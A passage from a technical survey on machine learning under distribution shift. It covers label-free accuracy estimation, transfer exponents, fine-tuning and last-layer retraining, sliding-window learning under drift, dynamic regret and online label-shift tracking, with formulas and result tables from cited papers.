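Both methods must fail if someone swaps the labels "cat" and "dog". The swap leaves the inputs unchanged, so no critic can agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. For a model that was 95% accurate, the estimated upper limit on error stays near 5%, while the true error is 95%. Every other label-free method has the same problem. In the example with odd and even points, the only lower limit on accuracy valid in both cases is zero.

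A few target labels remove the need for these assumptions. If a model's accuracy is about 80%, labelling 23 randomly chosen target examples gives an estimate with an average error of about 6.6 points, the same error as thresholded confidence gives.

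## How much labelled data does recovery take?

Repairing a model after a shift usually takes more labels than roughly estimating its accuracy. The number depends on how much the model has already learned about the target from the source data.

### The transfer exponent

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, describe this with a single number. Let $\mathcal{E}_S(h)$ and $\mathcal{E}_T(h)$ be the excess risks of a classifier $h$ on source and target, each relative to the best classifier in the class on that distribution. The *transfer exponent* is the smallest $\rho$ for which some constant $C$ satisfies

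$$\mathcal{E}_T(h) \le C\,\mathcal{E}_S(h)^{1/\rho}$$

for every classifier in the class. If $\rho = 1$, halving the source excess risk halves the limit on the target excess risk. If $\rho = 2$, the source excess risk has to fall to a quarter to achieve the same.

Suppose a clinic must find the right cutoff on a blood test. Target patients are spread evenly around the cutoff, but source patients become rarer closer to it. Misplacing the cutoff by a small distance $t$ then adds error proportional to $t$ on the target but only $t^2$ on the source, so $\rho = 2$. Transfer in the opposite direction is easier. If the source has more cases near the cutoff, or cleaner labels, the exponent can even be below 1, which means source labels are more useful than target labels.

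The exponent can be small even when the divergence is large. In another of Hanneke and Kpotufe's examples, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true cutoff is 0.5. Any cutoff's error on the target is at most twice its error on the source, so $\rho = 1$ and source data are almost as good as target data. But the divergence term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is 50 percentage points for this pair, regardless of the number of source labels.

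### Exchange rates between old and new labels

Suppose the same classifier is best on source and target. With $n_S$ source labels, $n_T$ target labels and a class of VC dimension $v$, the best excess risk that any method can guarantee is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{v}{n_S}\right)^{\frac{1}{(2-\beta_S)\rho}},\ \left(\frac{v}{n_T}\right)^{\frac{1}{2-\beta_T}}\right\}$$

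The numbers $\beta_S$ and $\beta_T$ lie between 0 and 1 and describe label noise. At 0 the noise is unrestricted and errors fall as one over the square root of the sample size, while at 1 errors fall as one over the sample size.

With $\beta = 0$ for both source and target, and ignoring $v$ and the constants, 10,000 source labels at $\rho = 2$ leave an excess risk of $10{,}000^{-1/4} = 0.1$, the same as 100 target labels leave ($100^{-1/2} = 0.1$). *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) restates the result that $n_S$ source labels count as $n_S^{1/\rho}$ target labels when source and target are equally noisy.

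| Transfer exponent | 10,000 source labels are worth | 1,000,000 source labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 target labels | 1,000,000 target labels |
| 1.5 | 464 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 32 |

A team with 10,000 source labels and $\rho = 2$ can double its effective sample with 100 target labels or 30,000 more source labels. The advantage of target labels grows as the required accuracy rises. Reaching an excess risk of 0.05 takes 400 target labels or 160,000 source labels, so source labels are cheaper only if each costs less than 1/400 as much as a target label.

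Nobody knows $\rho$ in advance, so Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure that buys source and target labels in rounds, doubling the budget each time, and stops when either sample is sufficient. Its total cost is close to that of buying only the cheaper sufficient sample. The procedure needs a large set of unlabelled target inputs, and the same classifier must be best for both source and target.

If the best classifier on the source is not also the best on the target, it has some excess risk $\Delta$ on the target. More source data can lower the bound on excess target risk to $\Delta$ but no further. If $\Delta$ is 0.05, about 400 target labels give as good a bound as unlimited source labels, and with more target labels than that, source data don't improve the bound.

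### When both samples together beat either alone

The minimum in the formula means that a learner could discard the less informative sample and lose at most a constant factor. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) shows that combining the samples can help much more than this on some problems. Suppose a classifier can tell cows from camels by their shape, the ground they stand on or the colour of their coats. In the source photos, shape and ground work equally well and colour does clearly worse. In the target photos, ground fails half the time and colour is 5 points worse than shape. A hundred target photos are enough to rule out ground but may be too few to separate colour from shape. Ten thousand source photos rule out colour, so a learner that uses both samples can identify shape as the best rule.

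In general, let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ be the excess risks that each sample can detect. The guarantee is then roughly the worst target excess risk among classifiers that pass both tests:

$$\sup\{\mathcal{E}_T(h) : \mathcal{E}_T(h)\le\varepsilon_T,\ \mathcal{E}_S(h)\le\varepsilon_S\}$$

Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that this is never smaller than the better of the two single-sample guarantees when both the loss and the model class are convex, as in linear regression with squared error.

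Common ways of combining source and target samples can do worse than using the better sample alone. If the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped and old examples outnumber new ones, a model trained on the pooled data predicts the old labels. Another method uses held-out target data to choose between a source-trained and a target-trained model, but its accuracy is limited by how precisely that small held-out set can compare the two, even if the source sample is unlimited. It is safer to keep the source-trained model unless the target-trained model beats it by more than chance would explain. Reeve (2024), in *An adaptive transfer learning perspective on classification in non-stationary environments*, notes that pooling may be best when source and target are close and ignoring the source may be best when they are unrelated, but that the strength of the relationship is typically unknown.

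### Pretraining, then fine-tuning

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, analyse the usual recipe in a simple model. The same coefficients $w^*$ are best on source and target, but the inputs vary in different directions. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients after each example, goes through $M$ source examples and then $N$ target examples. With $H$ as the covariance matrix of the target inputs, the excess risk is

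$$\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*)$$

so an error in a coefficient costs most in the directions where target inputs vary most. The part of the excess risk that comes from label noise, with variance $\sigma^2$, is of order

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{D_{\text{ft}}}{M/\log M} + \frac{D}{N/\log N}\right)$$

Here $D$ is roughly the number of directions that fine-tuning can learn from $N$ examples. $D_{\text{ft}}$ measures the noise left over from pretraining, which fine-tuning reduces. It is large if target inputs vary a lot in directions where source inputs hardly vary. Another term measures how wrong the starting coefficients were. Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form. The upper and lower bounds match up to constants when the signal is not much stronger than the noise and the two covariance matrices share their main directions. These bounds apply to each problem separately,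 whereas a minimax rate describes the hardest problem of a given kind.

About $N^2$ source examples can therefore replace $N$ target examples, provided the source inputs vary enough in the directions that matter most on the target. This is the same exchange rate as at $\rho = 2$, but here $N^2$ is sufficient and not always necessary, since $N$ source examples would be enough if the distributions were identical.

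Fine-tuning weakens the proviso, because a few target examples can correct errors in the widest directions. Wu and colleagues construct a case with two nonzero coefficients. A model trained on source examples learns the first coefficient quickly but barely learns the second. Target examples let it learn the second quickly, but their inputs also vary in many directions whose coefficients are zero. The table shows how many examples are needed to reach an excess risk of $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants.

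| Training data | Examples needed | At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | $\varepsilon^{-1.5}$ | 1,000,000 |
| Source only | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100,000,000 |
| Source, then target | $\varepsilon^{-1}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ source and $\varepsilon^{-1}\ln^2(1/\varepsilon)$ target | 92,000 source and 850,000 target |

The combination needs much less source data. It saves few target labels at this $\varepsilon$ because of the logarithms, but the saving grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. These savings are consistent with Hanneke and Kpotufe's result on linear regression, which applies to the hardest problem with a given relation between source and target risk. In this problem most of the coefficients are zero. Training starts them at zero, and small fine-tuning steps barely change them.

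The benefit of pretraining can disappear quickly as the shift grows. In simulations with 200 input dimensions, Wu and colleagues pretrained on 5,000 source examples and created the target by reversing the order of the source's $k$ highest-variance directions. This gave the target's highest-variance direction 25, 100 or 400 times the variance it had in the source. At 25 times, pretraining alone matched training on target data. At 100 times, it fell short, but fine-tuning on a few target examples closed the gap. At 400 times, fine-tuning needed nearly as many target examples as training without any source data.

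### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network's last layer turns the features computed by earlier layers into a prediction. If those features are still good after a shift, only the last layer has to be retrained on new labels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* using Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the type of bird, and the smallest of the four combinations of bird type and background has only 56 images.

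A network trained on Waterbirds images was 73.8% accurate on its worst group. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background. On Waterbirds and three other datasets, they then replaced the last layer with one fitted to held-out examples, using equal numbers from each group.

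| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type (Waterbirds) | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences (MultiNLI) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they show the price of the change if no shift occurs.

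Later work reported that retraining on held-out data helped even when that data was as unbalanced as the training set, but *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found a clear benefit only when the held-out set was better balanced. The experiments varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training and held-out sets, while holding the amount of data constant. Labels from rare groups therefore matter most. Blond men make up 1% of CelebA, so finding 100 of them by random sampling takes about 10,000 labels, although a balanced set with 100 examples from each of the four groups has only 400.

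The method also requires that the network learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues found the method less reliable when an easy cue, such as a handwritten digit in the same image, perfectly predicted whether the picture showed a car or a truck. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports that in vision transformers, a common type of image network, the final layers' features get worse when the new data differ from the pretraining data. Features from intermediate layers degrade less, so a new classifier may do better using those layers.

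### Choosing layers to fit the shift

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022), Lee, Chen and colleagues tuned one block of layers at a time and froze the rest. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial damage such as noise, tuning only the first block beat tuning everything by almost 3 percentage points on average. A middle block worked best when the target data contained new subtypes of familiar classes, and the last layer worked best when the labels were reversed, so that class 0 became class 9 and so on.

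Reusing a source model doesn't have to preserve its mistakes, as the case of reversed labels shows. Hanneke and Kpotufe's version of fine-tuning fails in that case because it searches only among classifiers that did well on the source. But a network with a new last layer keeps the old features and can still give the opposite answers.

Lee and colleagues also tested two natural shifts with CLIP, averaging three runs:

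| Layers tuned | New hospital (Camelyon17) | New regions and years (FMoW) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| Embedding (the input layer) | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |

They attribute the hospital result to differences in lighting, which early layers can correct, and the satellite result to differences in the shape and spacing of buildings. This explanation fits, but some results varied by 4 to 6 points between runs, and another optimiser gave smaller gaps. An automatic rule for choosing layers beat full fine-tuning but not the best choice by hand. They also used held-out target labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training, so they needed more labels than the training set contained.

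*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) sets a separate amount of tuning for each region of a robot-control model, depending on whether the shift affects appearance, layout, objects or instructions. But tuning too little can lose all the benefit of pretraining. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studied networks that approximate physics simulations, using 1,000 target examples. Tuning only the normalisation layers and the output layer, 0.05% of the weights, was worse than training from scratch in three of four comparisons and no better in the other. On one target with new shapes, full fine-tuning had an error of 0.0387, and an adapter, which freezes the old weights and adds about 5% more, had 0.0412. These figures come from a single draw of the data, so the small gap between full fine-tuning and the adapter is less certain than the poor results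 from tuning only the normalisation and output layers. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) warns that freezing early layers can also leave scanner artefacts and other local quirks uncorrected.

### How full fine-tuning damages good features

Full fine-tuning can make a network worse on inputs unlike the fine-tuning examples. *FACT* (2026) explains why with a linear model. In a version with two inputs, the prediction is $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$ and the true rule is $x_1 + x_2$. Pretraining has set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, while the output weight $v$ is new and starts at 0. The fine-tuning examples all have $x_2 = 0$.

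If only $v$ is trained, it rises to 1 and the model is correct on all inputs. If all the parameters are trained in small steps, $v$ and $b_1$ rise together and stop when $v\,b_1 = 1$. Gradient descent keeps $v^2 - b_1^2$ at its starting value of $-1$, so $v$ ends at about 0.79 and $b_1$ at about 1.27. The examples contain no information about $x_2$, so $b_2$ stays at 1, and predictions that depend on $x_2$ are 21% too low. The fine-tuning data doesn't reveal this problem, because the error on it is zero.

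As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2022 to train the last layer first and then the whole network. This works perfectly in this example, but *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) found that it isn't reliable. In its experiments, the last layer didn't reach the right weights in the first stage, and full training then distorted the features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning does. The paper instead studies smaller learning rates for the inner layers, which let them learn new features gradually. Its theory covers two-layer networks, so its relevance to large models is uncertain.

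Labelling a wider range of target cases addresses the problem more directly. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found that results depended on how well the few labelled examples represented the whole target. For example, a model may recover less accuracy from 200 labelled scans from one ward than from 50 taken across the hospital.

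### Keeping part of the old model

Weight averaging limits the damage by mixing the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

For a single coefficient, let $B$ be the squared error of the old value on the target and $V$ the variance of the new estimate, which is right on average. An average that gives the new estimate weight $\alpha$ has an expected squared error of $(1-\alpha)^2B + \alpha^2V$. This is smallest at $\alpha = B/(B+V)$, where it equals $BV/(B+V)$. If $B$ and $V$ are equal, averaging halves the error. The expected error is never less than half the smaller of $B$ and $V$, which agrees with Hanneke and Kpotufe's result that combining samples gains only a constant factor in linear regression. As target labels accumulate, $V$ shrinks and the best $\alpha$ moves towards 1.

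Averaging the weights of neural networks isn't the same as averaging their predictions. Weight averaging is safest when the new weights started from the old ones and haven't moved far. It may not help if the old model is out of date, as with Madaan and colleagues' averages of past models.

Another option is to keep the old model unchanged and train a second one to predict its errors. Jain, Bansak and their colleagues do this in *CTRL Your Shift* (2025) for tasks such as predicting refugees' employment in different locations, where some locations have only 50 past cases and others have 4,000. If 30% of refugees find work, the standard error of a local average is 6.5 percentage points with 50 cases and 0.7 with 4,000. A correction learned from 50 cases could easily be noise, so the method combines a small location's data with data from other locations where the general model makes similar errors.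 It outperformed the alternatives they tested across five datasets.

### A few examples in a language model

A language model can adapt to labelled examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. This is the fastest form of recovery because it needs no training. A simplified picture shows why a few examples can be enough. Suppose pretraining has taught the model $K$ possible rules, one of them is right, and each wrong rule disagrees with it on a share $q$ of inputs. After $n$ correctly labelled random examples, the expected number of wrong rules that still fit is at most

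$$K(1-q)^n$$

If a model is choosing among 1,000 candidate rules, and each wrong rule differs from the correct one on half of inputs ($q = 0.5$), 17 random labelled examples bring the probability that any wrong rule fits them all below 0.01. If the wrong rules differ from the correct one on only 5% of inputs, it takes 225 examples. A single example is enough to learn that "cat" and "dog" have been swapped if the model already considers the swap possible.

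On this view, no number of examples can select the right rule if the model doesn't already know it. If every spam message in the prompt mentions money, the model can't tell from the examples whether money is what makes a message spam. A wrong label can also eliminate the right rule, or force the model to see more examples before it can settle on one.

*Test-time training* on labelled examples trains a temporary copy of the model for a few steps, uses the copy to answer, and then discards it. The copy can learn a rule that the original would not have followed from a prompt. But it has far more weights than there are training examples, so it can overfit, and the training can distort its features as ordinary fine-tuning can.

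With only a few labels, it is hard to tell whether recovery has succeeded. A model that gets ten out of ten fresh examples right could still have an error rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Adapting a model may therefore take fewer labels than checking that it works.

### Do measured curves follow the theory?

Worst-case rates are much too pessimistic for very small samples. Lee and colleagues found that tuning early layers helped on damaged CIFAR-10 images with just one labelled image per class, ten in all. A bound of the form $v/n$ gives no useful guarantee at that size, since even a single block of a network has thousands of weights. The bound covers every classifier the network could represent, while fine-tuning starts from one that is already nearly right.

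The theory is better at explaining how the best method changes with the number of labels. Suppose that tuning all layers leaves an excess error of $5{,}000/n$ percentage points, while tuning one block leaves $1 + 1{,}000/n$, where the 1 is error that one block can't correct. With 1,000 labels, the excess errors are 5 points and 2 points. They are equal at 4,000 labels, and full tuning is better beyond that. Lee and colleagues' curves fit this pattern, since the advantage of tuning only the first block shrank as labels were added. The physics study fits it too, since full fine-tuning was already ahead at 1,000 examples. The crossing point depends on the shift and the model, so neither result predicts it for other tasks.

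The transfer exponent is harder to compare with experiments. It describes how useful source data is, so measuring it would require pretraining on several amounts of source data. Lee and colleagues varied only the number of target labels.

An operator can still learn a lot by training on random subsets of 100, 200 and 400 target labels and plotting accuracy against the number of labels. If the error falls from 20% to 15% between 100 and 400 labels, and the best attainable error is 10%, the excess error has halved. This fits a square-root rate, at which halving the excess again would take about 1,600 labels. In practice the best attainable error is unknown, so if the error levels off at 15%, the new data may be harder or the method may be changing too little of the model. Tuning more layers on the same labels can help distinguish these explanations.

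## How closely can a model follow data that keep changing?

After a single shift, a model improves as labels from the new distribution accumulate. If the distribution keeps drifting, old labels go out of date while new ones arrive, and beyond some point a larger training set makes the model worse. The error settles at a level that depends on how fast the distribution drifts.

### The best window

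Suppose one labelled example arrives at each step, and the learner trains on the latest $r$ of them. Having only $r$ examples causes a *statistical error* of about $C/\sqrt r$, where $C$ is larger for richer model classes. The age of the examples causes a *drift error*. If the distribution changes by at most $\Delta$ per step, the oldest example in the window comes from a distribution that differs from today's by at most about $\Delta r$. Together,

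$$\text{error}(r) \le \frac{C}{\sqrt r} + \Delta r$$

Error here means the largest gap, over all models in the class, between a model's average loss in the window and its true risk today. The model with the lowest average loss in the window has excess risk of at most twice this error. $\Delta$ is the most any model's risk can change in one step.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window and the error it leaves:

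$$r^* = \left(\frac{C}{2\Delta}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad \text{error}(r^*) = 3\left(\frac{C^2\Delta}{4}\right)^{1/3}$$

With $C = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.0001$, the best window is about 292 examples and the error is about 0.088.

| Window | Statistical error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.141 | 0.005 | 0.146 |
| 146 | 0.083 | 0.015 | 0.097 |
| 292 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 584 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.100 |
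| 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.200 | 0.222 |

A window half or twice the best length raises the total error by only 11 to 14%, so misjudging the drift $\Delta$ by a factor of almost three does little harm. Doubling the drift shortens the best window to 184 examples and multiplies the error by $2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$, an increase of about 26%.

Because $\Delta$ is the change per example, an operator can lower it by collecting labels faster. If spam changes at a fixed rate per day, labelling eight times as many messages a day halves the error. On a fixed distribution, four times as many labels would halve the error.

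Models trained by gradient descent face the same trade-off, with the step size in place of the window. Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, study a model whose best parameters move by about $\Delta$ per step. The risk curves upwards around its minimum with strength at least $\mu$, and the gradients have noise variance $\sigma^2$. With step size $\gamma$, the squared distance to the best parameters settles, up to constants, at

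$$\frac{\sigma^2\gamma}{\mu} + \frac{\Delta^2}{\gamma^2\mu^2}$$

Larger steps help the model keep up with the data but amplify the noise. The best step size grows with the drift rate $\Delta$ like $\Delta^{2/3}$, and the remaining distance grows like $\Delta^{1/3}$, as with the window. If the drift becomes eight times faster, the best step is four times as large and the distance doubles.

Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, carries part of each step into the next. This smooths out noise, but under drift the old gradients point towards where the best parameters used to be. Sahu and colleagues prove that heavy momentum causes a lag that no tuning can remove. In their experiments on problems from drifting linear regression to a small neural network, more momentum made tracking worse, while plain gradient descent tracked the drift fairly well.

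### From drifting concepts to discrepancy

The cube-root rate dates from the 1990s. Mohri and Muñoz Medina trace its history in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*. Helmbold and Long first studied a drifting rule with a fixed input distribution. Bartlett then let the joint distribution of inputs and labels drift, but limited the $L_1$ distance (the total absolute difference in probability) between the distributions at consecutive steps. Long showed that a class of VC dimension $d$ can reach an error of order $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$, and Barve and Long proved that no method can do better in general. Freund and Mansour found improvements for drift at a constant rate.

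For a linear classifier on 100 features, an error of 0.1 requires a $\Delta$ of about 0.00001, ignoring constants, so the distribution can change by only about 1% over a thousand examples.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina's contribution, in 2012, was a better measure of change. The $L_1$ distance counts every difference between two distributions, even one that affects no model in the class. They replaced it with the *discrepancy*, the largest change in any model's risk:

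$$\text{disc}(P,Q) = \sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\big|R_P(h) - R_Q(h)\big|$$

In one example, inputs fill a tall rectangle that slides downwards, and every classifier uses only the horizontal coordinate. The $L_1$ distance between the old and new input distributions can come arbitrarily close to 2, its maximum. But any two classifiers still disagree on the same fraction of inputs, so if the true rule is also in the class, the drift doesn't reduce accuracy. Similarly, a spam filter that only counts links is unaffected when messages get longer, provided that length is unrelated to whether they are spam.

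When $\Delta$ is the discrepancy, the bound for training on the latest $m$ examples holds with the same cube-root rate. The discrepancy is at most the $L_1$ distance times the largest possible loss, so the new bound is at least as tight in its dependence on the drift. It still requires a known limit on the drift in advance.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

In practice, nobody knows $\Delta$, and a fixed window is a compromise. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* notes that large windows may miss rapid drift and small ones may miss gradual change. Engineers have long adjusted windows by comparing recent data with older data. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) traces this approach to Kifer and colleagues, who in 2004 tested whether a reference window and a current window had the same distribution. ADWIN, a later detector,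 sets its window length automatically. Hoeffding adaptive trees place an ADWIN detector at every node of a decision tree, and adaptive random forests give each tree its own detectors.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, gave a method that provably comes close to the best window without estimating the drift. It starts with a window of $r = 1$ example. At each step, it compares every model's average loss on the latest $r$ examples with its average loss on the latest $2r$. If the largest difference for any model in the class is at most $4S(r)$, where $S(r)$ is a bound on the statistical error, the window doubles. Otherwise the algorithm stops and keeps the latest $r$ examples.

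The comparison works because a longer window always reduces the statistical error. If the two windows differ by no more than the noise, any extra drift error is too small to outweigh that reduction. If they differ by more, the distribution must have changed noticeably in the last $2r$ steps.

Write $P_T$ for today's distribution and $\hat r$ for the chosen window. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most a constant times

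$$\min_{r\le T}\left[\frac{C_1}{\sqrt r} + \max_{t<r}\,\text{disc}(P_T,P_{T-t}) + C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(\log(r+1)/\delta)}{r}}\right]$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the model class. The minimum matches, up to a double logarithm, what a learner could guarantee if it knew the drift. Without drift, the algorithm does almost as well as training on all the data. The theorem assumes independent examples, so it does not cover data such as consecutive video frames.

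The proof multiplies the statistical error by a large constant, 21. With $C=1$ and $\Delta=0.0001$, this raises the lowest point of the trade-off from 0.088 to about 0.67, before the logarithmic terms. The noise allowance also delays the response to a sudden shift. Suppose the learner has a long history, $S(r)$ is $1/\sqrt r$, and a shift changes some model's risk by 0.4. A thousand steps later, the model's average risk differs by about 0.195 between the windows of 1,024 and 2,048 examples. This exceeds the allowance of 0.125, so the algorithm correctly keeps the shorter window. But for roughly the first 450 steps after the shift, every pair of windows differs by less than its allowance (ignoring sampling noise), and the learner keeps using nearly all its old data.

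The algorithm must also search the whole class for the model whose error differs most between two windows. Mazzetto and Upfal show how to do this for binary classification and linear regression, but the search takes a lot of computation for large networks.

*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) removes another limitation for the simpler task of estimating how often each of several outcomes occurs. The earlier algorithm needs the number of possible outcomes $k$ in advance and assumes a statistical error of $\sqrt{k/r}$ for $r$ samples. But an online shop's product range changes, so $k$ may be hard to know, and most sales may come from a few products. With 10,000 sales, the formula gives an error of 0.32 for 1,000 products but 0.03 if only ten of them matter. The new algorithm estimates the error from the data, so it can use the smaller figure.

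### Dynamic regret

A window bound describes the error at one moment. *Dynamic regret* adds up the excess risk over a whole stream of $T$ steps:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R_t(f_t) - \min_{f}R_t(f)\Big)$$

Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best model at each step. Older work on online learning mostly used *static regret*, which compares the learner with the best single model for the whole stream. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) shows how weak that standard is with an example. The learner picks a number $x$ at each of $T$ steps, and its loss is $x^2$ in the first half of the stream and $x^2-2x$ in the second. The best choice is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, while the best fixed choice is ½. Always choosing ½ gives a loss ¼ higher than the best choice at every step, so a learner with no static regret can still have a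 dynamic regret of $T/4$.

In the worst case, dynamic regret grows in proportion to time. If a coin toss at each step decides whether to swap the labels "cat" and "dog", every learner is wrong half the time on average, however much data it has seen. The comparator is always right, so the average regret after $T$ steps is $T/2$.

Besbes and colleagues therefore limit the total change by a *variation budget* $V_T$:

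$$\sum_{t=2}^{T}\;\sup_{f}\,\big|R_t(f)-R_{t-1}(f)\big| \le V_T$$

They prove that if the budget grows in proportion to $T$, so does the regret of any method. If the budget grows more slowly than $T$, average regret per step can fall to zero. The table gives the best possible rates, up to constants. Every local minimum of a convex risk is a global minimum, and a strongly convex risk also curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. The learner sees either a noisy gradient, which gives a direction for improving the model, or only a noisy value of the risk.

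| What the learner sees, and the type of risk | Regret with budget $V_T$ | Regret if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients of a strongly convex risk | $\sqrt{V_T T}$ | $\log T$ |
| Gradients of a risk that is only convex | $V_T^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Values of a strongly convex risk | $V_T^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$ | $\sqrt T$ |

The results assume bounded risks and gradients, and a best model that never lies on the edge of the allowed set. The lower limits also assume independent noise. Besbes and colleagues prove these limits by dividing the stream into batches and drawing one of two nearly identical risk functions at random for each batch. The functions are so similar that the learner can't reliably tell them apart before the batch ends, but different enough that a wrong guess leads to meaningfully higher risk.

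A simple method achieves the rates for convex risks. It restarts an ordinary online learner every $b$ steps, which limits the regret to about

$$\frac{T}{b}\sqrt b + 2bV_T$$

The first term is the regret from learning afresh in each batch, and the second is the regret from change within batches. Balancing them is the same trade-off as choosing a window, and the best $b$ is of order $(T/V_T)^{2/3}$. If the change is $\Delta$ per step, then $V_T = \Delta T$, and the regret per step is of order $\Delta^{1/3}$.

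The method requires knowing the budget in advance. Suppose an engineer who can observe only noisy values of a strongly convex risk sets the restarts for a constant budget, but the true budget grows like $T^{1/4}$. The guarantee is of order $T^{11/12}$ instead of $T^{3/4}$, which is ten times worse over a million steps.

### Following class frequencies without labels

These rates apply when the learner gets feedback on the model's loss, which normally requires labels. Pure label shift is an exception, because the learner can use the confusion matrix $C$ to turn a fixed classifier's predictions into an unbiased estimate of the current class frequencies. If the frequencies keep changing, the learner can repeat this estimate at every step, though with only a few inputs per step, each estimate is noisy.

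Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, use the estimates to update the model itself. Label shift doesn't change the model's risk within each class, so they compute each class's risk from stored source data and weight it by the class's estimated frequency. This gives an unbiased estimate of today's risk. Gradient descent on this estimate has a dynamic regret of order $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, where the budget $V_T$ is now the total change in class frequencies.

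The right step size depends on $V_T$, which nobody can observe. The ATLAS method therefore runs several copies of the model, each with twice the step size of the one before, and gives more weight to copies with a lower estimated risk so far. It needs only nine copies for 10,000 steps, and it achieves the same rate without needing the value of $V_T$. The proof requires a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, as in logistic regression.

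Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, avoid that requirement by leaving the classifier unchanged. They track only the class frequencies and reweight the classifier's predicted probabilities to match, so the classifier can be a deep network or a set of decision trees. Their tracker combines running averages that start at different times, which smooths the noisy estimates over long stretches when frequencies are stable and over short ones when they change. Its regret is of order $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, without requiring $V_T$ as an input, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

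The two guarantees measure regret against different comparators. Bai and colleagues compare the learner with the best model in the class at each step. The 2023 paper compares the learner with its own original classifier, reweighted with the true frequencies, so a weak classifier can have low regret and still make many mistakes. Both proofs treat the confusion matrix as known, which in the 2023 analysis strictly requires the number of labelled source examples to grow with the square of the number of steps.

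In Bai and colleagues' simulations, ATLAS helped most when frequencies changed fast. On synthetic data with 100 unlabelled inputs per step, the fixed model had an error of 7.8%, gradient descent with a single step size 5.5%, and ATLAS 4.0%. When frequencies changed slowly, gradient descent with a single step size did slightly better than ATLAS (5.35% against 5.44%), and an older method that averages all past estimates did better than both (4.70%). A variant of ATLAS that uses patterns in the shift, such as a regular cycle, reduced the error further in most cases.

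Baby, Garg and their colleagues ran similar tests over 1,000 steps of ten inputs each. The table gives error rates in percent when class frequencies change rapidly.

| Data | Fixed model | ATLAS | Frequency tracking | True frequencies known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 16 | 13 | 10 | 5.4 |
| Satellite images | 13 | 10 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| Clothing images | 15 | 12 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
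| Research papers | 23 | 21 | 19 | 7.7 |

By design, the experiments set aside few labelled source examples for adaptation. This puts ATLAS at a disadvantage, since the competing methods improved when they had more. On the research papers, even the best tracking method achieved only about a quarter of the improvement that the true frequencies would have allowed, so a method with the best possible rate can still be far from the comparator after 1,000 steps.

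Most of these experiments also simulated the shift by resampling, so the label shift assumption held exactly. If the appearance of a class also changes, the confusion matrix is wrong and neither guarantee applies. Both papers include one dataset with a natural shift, in which phone sensors record how people are travelling, and report that their methods did well on it.

### An ensemble for any learner

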